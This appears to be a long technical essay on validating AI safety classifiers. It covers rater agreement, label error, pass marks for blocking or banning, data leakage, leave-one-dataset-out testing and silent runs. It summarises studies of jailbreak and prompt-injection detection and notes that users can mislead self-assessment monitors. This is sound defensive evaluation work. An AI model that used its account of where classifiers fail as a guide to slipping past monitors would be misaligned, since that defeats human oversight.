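*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, describes a sound way to collect labels. Two people judged each output without seeing which model had produced it, what the automated scorer had decided, or each other's judgement. They could mark a case as ambiguous, and a third expert settled the uncertain ones. The researchers calculated agreement before the third expert stepped in, because agreement after discussion is always high and is a poor measure of how clear the policy is.

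Raters will still disagree, and the simplest measure of how much, the percentage of items on which they agree, is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two raters label 1,000 prompts. Both call 30 of them harmful and 930 harmless. They disagree about the other 40, with each rater alone in calling 20 of them harmful. They agree on 96% of the prompts, but if they had each picked 5% of the prompts at random, they would have agreed on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

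$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for larger groups of raters.

The example is close to a real result. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated hateful images, the first two raters agreed on 96.0% of the images but had an alpha of only 0.562. Most disagreements came from ambiguous details, such as a choice of colours, and few from explicit props such as a noose. For text, *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between people who labelled prompts as harmful or safe. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose cases that a strong guard model had got wrong.

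*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha can look too low when one label dominates, and sensibly reports raw agreement beside them. But a low kappa on rare harm often also reflects real disagreement. In the example above, the raters agreed on only 30 of the 70 prompts that at least one of them called harmful. Measuring sensitivity requires labels for exactly those prompts. The clearest report would give the two-by-two table of the raters' decisions, from which readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa and alpha.

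### How label errors limit measured accuracy

Now suppose a perfect classifier is tested against labels from raters who make mistakes. The test set has 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful on a careful reading of the policy. The raters recognise 90 of these and also label 1% of the harmless conversations, 99 in all, as harmful. The classifier flags exactly the 100 harmful conversations. The raters labelled 189 conversations as harmful and the classifier flagged 90 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 48%.

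In general, the highest sensitivity that a perfect classifier can show is the raters' own PPV:

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence in the test set, $s$ the share of harmful items that the raters recognise and $f$ the share of harmless items that they wrongly label as harmful. If half of the test set were harmful, the same raters would give the perfect classifier a sensitivity of 99%, but it would appear to flag 9% of harmless conversations. So a pass mark of 95% sensitivity, or of 0.1% false positives, may be out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier.

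Label errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the developer trained it on labels from the same raters, it may have learned their mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct.

Testers should re-examine every item on which the classifier and the raters disagree, along with a random sample of the items on which they agree. Checking only the disagreements is biased, because it can only correct labels that counted against the classifier. Deleting the disputed items is worse. *Shieldstral* does something like this for training data, using a language model to check the labels of public datasets and dropping the items on which the model disagrees. That may be reasonable for training, but in a test set it would remove many of the hard cases and favour any classifier that resembles the checking model.

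There is little direct evidence on how much label error matters for safety classifiers in practice. *Paved with True Intents* replaced the original training labels with new human ones for the same prompts, and the average F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, but it concerns errors in training labels, which partly cancel out over many examples, unlike errors in test labels at low prevalence.

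### When another model supplies the labels

Human labels are slow and expensive, so many developers use a stronger model to produce the reference labels. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three language models given the same written policy agreed unanimously more often than three people did in all three harm categories. A model can also apply a revised policy the same day, whereas retraining every group of raters after each revision costs too much.

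But consistent labels may still be wrong, and they change with the choice of reference model. The three automated judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, had pairwise kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. Their results showed broadly similar trends when averaged over many samples, so a model reference may be safer for comparing two classifiers than for stating the sensitivity of one. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compared an automated judge with three people. Each person disagreed with 5 to 15 of the judge's 76 "unsafe" labels and with 0 to 3 of its 76 "safe" labels. The judge seems to have been too strict, although the sample was small and all three people had co-written the paper.

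The most important recent case is self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in October in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction for the same model to assess the conversation. The model records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment takes little extra computation.

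On Fable 5, self-assessment had a false positive rate of 1% and flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. The share rose to 94% for high-priority conversations, perhaps because those are more blatant.

The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not sensitivity to real harm. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are truly harmful, and misses another 200 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000. At best, all 780 are truly harmful and it also catches the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, for a sensitivity of 98%. At worst, the 780 include all 200 harmless conversations and only 580 harmful ones, and it catches none of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, for a sensitivity of 58%. Both cases are consistent with the published percentages.

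Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the stronger classifier also supplied the labels for the 1% false positive rate, some of those "false" positives may have been real misuse. But a user who gets the model to treat a request as innocent may also get it to assess the request as innocent. Anthropic describes its classifiers as prompted or specially trained Claude models, so the reference probably shares some blind spots with the model it is checking, and comparing the two would not expose them.

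To find out, people would have to label a random sample of conversations, including some that neither model flagged. The same gap exists in Anthropic's review of contractors' conversations, which it carried out after discovering that its biology filters had been off for them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many were real misuse, but not how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed.

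### Pass marks for each action

Whether 78% and 1% are good enough depends on what action a flag triggers. At the earlier example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a classifier with those rates would raise about 128 false flags for each true one. That many false flags would be intolerable for blocking but may be fine for deciding which conversations another classifier should examine. The pass marks below illustrate how the requirements could change with the action, and no standards body has endorsed them.

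| Action after a flag | Who bears the cost of a false flag | Illustrative pass mark | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Hardly anyone, though logs contain private text | Finds more harm than a random sample of the same size | Internal validation |
| Send to a second classifier | The company, through computing costs | Sensitivity of at least 98%; flag rate of at most 10% | Internal validation and a silent run |
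| Send to a human reviewer | Reviewers, and users whose conversations strangers read | PPV of at least 10% | External validation |
| Steer the reply or switch to a weaker model | Users who get a worse answer | Sensitivity of at least 90%; false positive rate of at most 0.2% | External validation |
| Block the reply | Users who cannot do their work | Sensitivity of at least 95%; false positive rate of at most 0.05% | External validation, tests against evasion, then an impact study on part of the traffic |
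| Suspend or ban the account | One person, who may lose a tool they depend on | At least 99% of bans correct, after human review and with a right of appeal | All of the above, counted by account |

The first stage of a cascade can tolerate many false positives, but it needs very high sensitivity because later stages check only what it flags. A ban system, by contrast, can miss most attackers and still be useful if nearly everyone it bans deserves it. To reach a PPV of 99% at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 95%, a classifier could wrongly flag only about one in a million harmless prompts. No company should expect a score on a single prompt to be that accurate, so a ban needs repeated evidence and human review.

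A classifier should pass only if the lower end of its confidence interval is at or above the pass mark. If it catches 57 of 60 harmful conversations, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 98%, so the test does not establish that its true sensitivity is at least 90%. The marks should also apply separately to each language in the claim, because a combined score can hide poor results in Spanish behind good ones in English.

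### Fixing the marks and judging the result

A team that sees the results before setting its criteria can often find a definition, a threshold or a group of users for which its classifier passes, even if it acts in good faith. Suppose a team tries ten classifiers that each truly catch 90% of harmful prompts, and tests each on a fresh set of 100 harmful prompts. The chance that at least one of them scores 95% or more is about 45%. If the team reports only that one, a classifier that truly catches 90% will appear to meet a 95% pass mark.

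AI companies sometimes publish goals beforehand. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February, to build an internal method for finding ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such findings. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company declared the goal met in October. Publishing the goal and date made it harder to redefine success later. But the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement, and the company applied the test itself.

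Neither the people who built the classifier nor anyone whose launch depends on it should decide whether it passes. The safety team and the product team can agree on the pass marks together, since the safety team worries more about missed harm and the product team more about blocked customers. A separate group then keeps the test set, runs the test and publishes the result whether or not the classifier passes. That group should be outside the company if the classifier is used for bans or covers the most dangerous subjects.

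*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist from medicine, lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. Several apply directly to safety classifiers. Researchers should define the outcome and explain why they chose it. If judging the outcome takes interpretation, they should describe the judges' qualifications and demographics, and any steps taken to blind them. They should also justify the sample size, explain how they set thresholds, give confidence intervals for key subgroups, and say where readers can find the protocol and registration, or say that they don't exist.

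A study can follow the whole checklist and still be bad, as long as it reports its faults. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely a study reports its work, but not how good the work is. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) sets out 34 questions for judging bias and quality, 18 of them for tests of an existing model. These include whether the data represent the intended population, whether any training data leaked into the test, and whether developers who rebalanced rare and common cases tested the model on data that had not been rebalanced.

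One PROBAST+AI question, whether the people who assessed the outcome did so without knowing the predictors (the information the model uses), does not carry over to safety classifiers. A radiologist can look for a fracture without seeing the patient's risk score or the facts behind it, but a content rater has to read the same text as the classifier. Even if raters don't see the classifier's score, a misleading prompt may fool them and the classifier in the same way. Extra information, such as what the account did next, would help with some cases.

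Both documents came out of expert surveys and consensus meetings. Following them would make a company's evidence easier to judge, but neither sets a pass mark for any measure or defines how much evidence is enough.

### Using a classifier before the evidence is complete

The main objection to setting the claim, the labels and the pass marks before testing is that it delays protection people need now. A new model may be able to help an attacker on the day it is released, and if the company waits months for labels and a validation study, the model has no filter in the meantime.

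One option is to use the classifier provisionally, with a milder action than the company eventually wants, such as a weaker model instead of a block, or a review instead of a ban. The company sets an end date, perhaps 90 days away, and commits to collecting the missing evidence by then, including labels for a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag. If the classifier meets the pass marks, the company can move to the stricter action.

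The wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 partly resembles provisional use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model presents the margin as an interim setting while the company improves its classifiers, but gives no date for narrowing it. The margin is also stricter than the intended setting, whereas provisional use would be milder.

That difference points to a weakness in the proposal. A milder action suits harms that a company can correct later, such as spam or insults, but logging a conversation does little good if the user leaves with instructions for a weapon. For harms that severe, it may be better to block on thin evidence, and the most urgent evidence to collect is then about the harmless requests the classifier blocks. A silent run before launch can supply much of that evidence within days.

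Provisional use of a filter also changes the traffic that the company is using as evidence. Once the filter acts, honest users rephrase their questions or go elsewhere, and attackers start looking for gaps. The company could leave a random share of conversations unfiltered for comparison, but that would be hard to defend when the filter is for biological weapons.

The end date may be the weakest part. Temporary measures tend to stay, and Epic's first sepsis model remained in use even after critical studies. If the company still lacks the evidence after 90 days, switching off the filter would expose people to harm, but leaving it on would make the deadline meaningless. The company could instead restrict the main model to vetted users until the evidence is ready. Because that would drive away customers, it should commit to the restriction publicly before launch and give someone outside the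 company the authority to enforce it.

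## First gate: development and internal validation

Once a team has settled the claim, the labels and the pass marks, it can collect examples, train a classifier and test it for the first time. To pass this gate, the classifier only has to work on new examples from the sources that supplied its training data. Classifiers often pass for the wrong reasons, usually because of how the team collected and divided its examples.

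### Where the examples come from

Public datasets are the easiest place to start because they are free and already labelled. But many contain only attacks or only ordinary text, so the harmful and harmless examples in a training set tend to differ in ways unrelated to harm. Developers of guard models also train on these datasets, so a downloaded model may already have been trained on the examples used to test it.

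Synthetic examples fill gaps but introduce their own patterns. Developers often get harmless training replies by giving harmful prompts to a model that refuses them, and harmful replies by giving such prompts to a model without safety training. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the labels in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, has 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A classifier can therefore do well on either dataset by looking for an apology, although a reply can apologise and then give the instructions anyway. The developers of another dataset, Aegis2, added 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which offer other help or explain the danger instead of simply refusing. A team could also write harmful replies that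 open with an apology.

Logged traffic is closest to real use, but the team may not be allowed to read it. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that privacy policies and contracts can keep staff from inspecting customers' prompts, and that some arrangements also keep other models from reading them. Harmful examples are also rare in ordinary logs. If the team finds them by searching the old filter's flags, it will collect the kinds of misuse that the old filter already caught.

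### Keeping related items together

Suppose a dataset holds 100 attack templates, each in ten slightly different versions. If the team trains on a random 80% of these prompts and tests on the rest, almost every test prompt will share a template with prompts in the training set. A classifier that has memorised the templates will then appear to recognise new attacks. This is an example of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training set.

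Leakage from duplicate samples can be severe. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) reports that only 22% of the 97,479 samples in SecretBench, a dataset for finding passwords and keys left in program code, are unique. The paper counts two samples as near-duplicates only if the number of names and values they share, divided by the number that appear in either, is above 0.8 when repeats are ignored and above 0.7 when they are counted. A rule like this misses paraphrases and translations, so for prompts a team should also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

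The effect of removing near-duplicates on accuracy depends on the dataset. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers classifiers that recognise malicious software from pictures of its code. Removing near-duplicates lowered their accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and had no measurable effect on the two with little or none. The resulting reduction in training data did not explain the drop.

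Removing duplicates does not help when training and test items share an author. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in one Twitter dataset, and that their tweets appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier could score well by learning how those two people write. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes how earlier researchers addressed this problem. They added hateful tweets from another dataset, kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class, and put all of a user's tweets in either the training set or the test set.

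Developers can also hold out kinds of attack. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) kept whole types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) out of the training data. The AUC stayed very high, but the share of jailbreaks the classifier missed rose to 8%.

A practical rule is to link any two items that are near-duplicates or that share a user, conversation or template, and to put each linked group entirely in training or entirely in testing. A popular jailbreak can link thousands of users into one group, and the team may then have to drop most copies of that jailbreak.

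### Overfitting and optimism

A model overfits when it matches quirks of its training data that do not recur in new data. Optimism is the amount by which its score on the training data exceeds its score on new data from the same population. Collins and colleagues illustrate both with a model that predicts deaths among patients in a trauma trial, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. The model had an AUC of 0.815 when they fitted it to all 20,207 patients. When they fitted it to small samples, starting at 200 patients, and scored it on those same patients, its AUCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

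Cross-validation is the most common way to get a fairer estimate of a classifier's performance. The team divides the data into equal parts, usually five or ten, trains a model on all but one of them, and tests it on the remaining part. It repeats this until every part has served as the test set, then averages the scores.

The bootstrap estimates the optimism itself. The team draws a sample as large as the original dataset, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It builds a new model on this sample and scores that model twice, on the sample and on the original data. The difference is one estimate of optimism. After about 500 rounds, the team subtracts the average difference from the score of the model built on all the data:

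$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corrected}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{apparent}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\text{AUC}_{b,\,\text{sample}} - \text{AUC}_{b,\,\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of rounds. If the apparent AUC is 0.95, and the bootstrap models average 0.96 on their own samples and 0.91 on the original data, the optimism is 0.05 and the corrected AUC is 0.90.

Cross-validation and bootstrapping work only if each round repeats every choice that depended on the data, including the choice of features. For safety classifiers, they should also divide or resample groups of linked prompts rather than single prompts. Rebuilding a linear probe 500 times is easy, but few teams could retrain a large language model that often, so teams may have to use five rounds or a single split.

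### One test set that nobody touches

Collins and colleagues generally advise against setting test data aside during development. A split leaves less data for building the model and often too little for testing it, and a team that dislikes the result can split the data again. They make an exception for models that take too much computation to rebuild repeatedly, as long as the development and test sets are both very large.

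Safety classifiers often fall under that exception. Another reason to keep a sealed test set is that a team may try dozens of models, prompts and thresholds, and cross-validation does not correct for picking the best of them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a language model used as a classifier caught between 11% and 93% of indirect prompt injections (commands hidden in an email or document that an AI system reads), depending only on the wording of its instructions. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. A team that picks the wording by looking at test results needs a new test set to get an unbiased estimate of performance.

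*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of models that judge safety, is a good example of keeping test data separate from development. None of its 42,899 test examples came from a benchmark used in training, and the researchers used them only after making all their choices on other data. However, the examples all derive from 1,400 original items, run through several models and attack methods, so they hold far less independent information than 42,899 unrelated examples would. The labels also describe the original prompt, not the reply, so a harmless refusal can be labeled harmful because the request was.

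### Leaving out whole datasets

For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secret information, and ordinary text such as business emails. His main classifier was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

The probe had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test sets from the same sources, so there was almost none of the optimism that the bootstrap corrects. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The AUC over all these predictions was 0.912. He repeated the comparison with three other models.

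| Model under the probe | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with each dataset left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.) The true gaps may be slightly larger, because Fomin chose the layer to use in each model partly by its accuracy in the leave-one-out test.

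Most of the problems don't show up in the averages. Fomin merged two of the datasets because both consist of attempts to extract a password. Of the resulting 17 datasets, 11 contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so accuracy on them is the share of attacks caught or of harmless texts passed. The table gives the results for the Llama probe.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
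| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 43% caught |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 56% caught |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71% caught |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79% caught |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 91% caught |
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 99% caught |
| Enron | Business emails | 17.4% wrongly flagged |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 7.6% wrongly flagged |
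| SoftAge | Work-related prompts | 4.9% wrongly flagged |
| OpenOrca | Instructions and questions | 2.0% wrongly flagged |
| Dolly | Instructions and questions | 0.4% wrongly flagged |

The probe caught 99.5% of Mosscap test prompts when its training data included other examples from Mosscap. A good result with one model does not always carry over to another. The Llama probe caught 99% of InjecAgent, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

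### Why a classifier learns the source

Every Mosscap prompt is an attack that comes with the same system prompt about a secret password, and every Enron text is a harmless email. A classifier that recognises the system prompt and the email headers will label both datasets correctly without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut scores well in cross-validation because each test part contains the same system prompt and email headers as the training data. It no longer helps when Mosscap is left out of training and used only for testing, because the classifier has never seen that system prompt.

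Fomin measured in several ways how easily this could happen. He first trained a classifier to guess which of the 18 datasets a sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against about 5.6% for guessing. That shows the information is available, not that the harm classifier uses it. He therefore also checked how far the classifier's weights depended on single datasets. For this he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each feature $j$ he calculated its retention:

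$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight with all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$. A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts, and on Gemma 22 were. The count depends heavily on the cut-off: on Llama it ranges from 14% to 56% of the top 50 for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

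Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. A missing dataset may also contain new kinds of attacks or use a different definition of malicious. The gap also appears outside single-class datasets, averaging 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts.

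Fomin tried seven standard remedies. One penalised the classifier during training for encoding the source, and another removed the 16 directions in the model's internal representations that best identified the source. Four reweighted or balanced the data, and the last switched off the shortcut features on Gemma. Overall results changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Removing the 16 directions did the most damage, raising accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but cutting it on InjecAgent by 34, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. The signals for source and harm seem to overlap, so removing the source signal also damages the harm signal.

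The probe was still useful for detecting indirect injections. With the probe and Meta's LlamaGuard each set to flag 3% of harmless text, the probe caught 60% of these injections, even in datasets left out of its training, while LlamaGuard caught 27%. LlamaGuard was better at detecting plainly harmful requests, catching 97% of them compared with the probe's 64%. A team that needs to detect both kinds of input might combine the two classifiers.

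### The procedure, and its medical relative

Medicine has a close equivalent, internal-external cross-validation, in which researchers leave out one hospital, region or study at a time. Collins and colleagues describe its use for a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, built on data from 74,944 adults in nine regions of the UK. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 as each region was left out in turn.

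The regions were places where doctors might use the model, and each had patients who deteriorated and patients who did not. Public prompt datasets such as HarmBench were compiled for research and are not settings where a classifier will be deployed, so good results across them are weaker evidence than good results across regions. The test is most informative when the sources are a company's own products, customer groups or languages.

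A team can run it as follows.

1. List the sources and merge those that are close relatives. AdvBench and HarmBench are so similar that the probe caught 71% of harmful requests when Fomin left out one at a time, but only 45% when he left out the whole category.
2. Remove near-duplicates across sources and seal the final test set, preferably made of whole sources.
3. Leave out one source. Build the classifier from scratch on the rest, and choose its features, settings and threshold there too.
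4. Test it on the source left out. Record sensitivity for harmful items and the false positive rate for harmless ones, and the AUC if the source has both.
5. Repeat for every source. Report each result with its confidence interval, and draw attention to the worst.
6. Run ordinary cross-validation on the same data. A large gap means that the classifier depends on having seen the source.
7. Build the final classifier on all the sources and run it once on the sealed test set.

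With 17 sources, leaving out one at a time means training 17 classifiers. A probe takes only minutes to train, but training a large model 17 times could take too much compute. Leaving out a few sources at a time is a reasonable compromise.

Faulkner and colleagues used this method on 13 datasets to test models that predict whether a guard model's decision is right. The three open guard models they studied were right only 58% to 69% of the time on average, and missed about half of the harmful items. The best predictors found many of these errors, but their performance varied sharply depending on which dataset was left out.

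### Signs of a false pass

Any of the following should make a team distrust a good result.

- A word-count model does nearly as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so that telling the sources apart and detecting harm were the same task. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but a simple method that counts words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. On HarmBench, which was new to them, the probes caught at most 31% of the requests.
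- Harmless rewrites still trigger flags. Wang and colleagues replaced the dangerous part of each request but kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these.
- Deleting an innocent phrase changes the verdict. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this check. A language model proposes surface patterns, statistical tests keep those that go with a label, and a second model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but not the meaning. In a test on sentence pairs, one classifier relied on nine of ten such patterns and another, trained on the same data, on six.
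- Newly written prompts bring the score down. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, and the best overall fell from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. There were only 145 new prompts and they may have been harder, but another model lost just 6.5 points.
- The average depends on easy sources. In Fomin's data, the harmless instruction sets were easy under either test and made the overall gap look smaller.
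- Nobody can say how many versions the team tried, or how often it looked at the test set.

### What a pass permits

A classifier that passes may proceed to external validation and score live traffic in a silent run, but it should not yet block, reroute or report anyone. Even the leave-one-out results come from temporary classifiers, each built without one source, and the final classifier has not yet scored any real traffic. Fomin also warns that his test does not cover attackers who adapt.

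His Llama probe would not get that far if it had to meet the targets in the earlier invented claim, which were to flag at least 90% of harmful items and at most 0.2% of harmless ones. Of the six all-harmful datasets, it clearly meets the first target only on InjecAgent. It flags 90.8% of AdvBench, but with 520 prompts the lower end of the confidence interval is about 88%. It misses the second target on all five harmless datasets. A team in this position should look at the harmful items the classifier missed in HarmBench and the harmless ones it flagged in Enron, collect more varied examples of both kinds, and repeat the test with at least one source the team has not used before.

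## Second gate: external validation on unseen traffic

The first gate tests a classifier only on examples its developers collected. External validation tests the same classifier on traffic from another time, product, language or group of users, which gives the first real evidence of how it will perform in its intended setting. The main obstacle is that harm is rare in real traffic, so ten million exchanges may contain very few harmful ones.

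### Freezing the classifier

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that an external validation uses the model exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting the model to the new data and then reporting its accuracy would be another round of development.

Before collecting any test traffic, the team freezes everything that can change the safety classifier's verdict: the weights, the threshold, the instructions if the classifier is a prompted language model, and the code that extracts text from documents or shortens long conversations. It also records the version of each. If the team later moves the threshold because the results were disappointing, it needs new traffic for the test.

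Outside testers cannot stop a vendor from updating a commercial service, but they can record which version they tested. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, which screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The vendor released new versions almost daily during the study, each with its own identifier, so he did all three main runs on one version in one day. His results apply to that version, and a customer who signs up a month later will probably get a different one.

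### Choosing the test populations

The test data should represent the people and setting the company plans to use the classifier for. Riley and colleagues observe that most external validations instead use whatever data are convenient. They also distinguish two aims that need different data. A test of reproducibility uses a population much like the one behind the training data, such as next month's traffic from the same chat app. A test of transportability uses a deliberately different population, and testers should expect performance to change.

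| What differs | Possible test population | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Traffic from the month after the team froze the classifier | New slang, a news event, a jailbreak that has just spread |
| Product | API traffic, for a classifier built on chat traffic | Long system prompts, program code, text that other software wrote |
| Language | Conversations that users wrote in Spanish | Idioms that translated English test items would not contain |
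| User group | Nurses, security staff, teenagers | Honest questions that resemble misuse |

A tester who compares results only by language can miss larger differences between speakers. Tuzhykov found that Tuteliq Detect caught 92.6% of harmful messages in Ukrainian and 88.6% of those in English. It also wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless messages in Ukrainian and 1.3% in English, though the intervals overlap. The gap between speakers was larger, with the service catching 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of those in which a third party reported ongoing harm. Tuzhykov did not use the settings the service offers for such reports, so a customer who does might get better results.

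### The silent run

Unlike scoring old logs, running the classifier silently on live traffic also tests the software around it and limits its input to the information available at that moment.

The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset. From August to December 2020, researchers recorded its predictions for new patients but did not show the predictions to the doctors. On these patients, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

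The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the model had learned from JPEGs and the new images were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on the old and new data together. Because it had used the first silent trial to repair the model, it ran a second, in which the AUC was 0.91. A chat product that strips out line breaks, or passes on only the last few messages, could worsen a text classifier's performance in much the same way.

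*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a similar case, involving a checker for an AI agent's output. On the first day of silent running, a rule against repeated boilerplate wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The error would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it that day, and the checker then raised no flags for 26 days. That is some evidence about false alarms but almost none about sensitivity, which the developers tested offline with six faults. The checker caught all six, but with so few faults the true miss rate could be nearly 40%.

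*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies, few of which report checking the model's output against the facts at the site. It also notes that medicine has no formal guidelines for such trials, so AI companies have no ready-made protocol to copy.

Harmful replies still reach users during a silent run. If the company already has a filter, it can leave that filter on, as long as the new classifier scores each prompt before the old filter acts. Otherwise the test leaves out everything the old filter blocks. Even with this order, blocked prompts have no replies, so a classifier that scores whole exchanges is only partly tested.

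### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

The flag rate is available on the first day and needs no labels, but it counts right and wrong flags together:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Suppose a silent run covers ten million exchanges and the classifier flags 5,000, a flag rate of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same rate for Constitutional Classifiers++. The false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag is right, to about 0.05%, if every flag is wrong. If half are right, there are 2,500 wrong flags among almost ten million harmless exchanges, and the false positive rate is 0.025%.

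When harm is rare, the flag rate is roughly an upper bound on the false positive rate. That may be enough to show that a classifier will not bother many users. But it doesn't measure missed harm, because a system that flagged 5,000 exchanges at random would have the same flag rate. The flag rate also depends on the traffic. If attackers double their attempts, it rises even if the classifier treats harmless users the same.

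### How many harmful items a test needs

Suppose a classifier catches all 300 harmful items in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses is

$$(1 - m)^{300}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $m$ is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than that. Dividing three by the number of items approximates this bound, giving 3% for 100 items and 10% for 30.

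Finding the 300 harmful exchanges is harder. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample needs about 3 million exchanges to contain them. One person reading an exchange a minute would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work, to get through the sample. Harmless exchanges are plentiful, and testing 6,000 of them without a false flag is enough to put an upper bound of 0.05% on the false positive rate.

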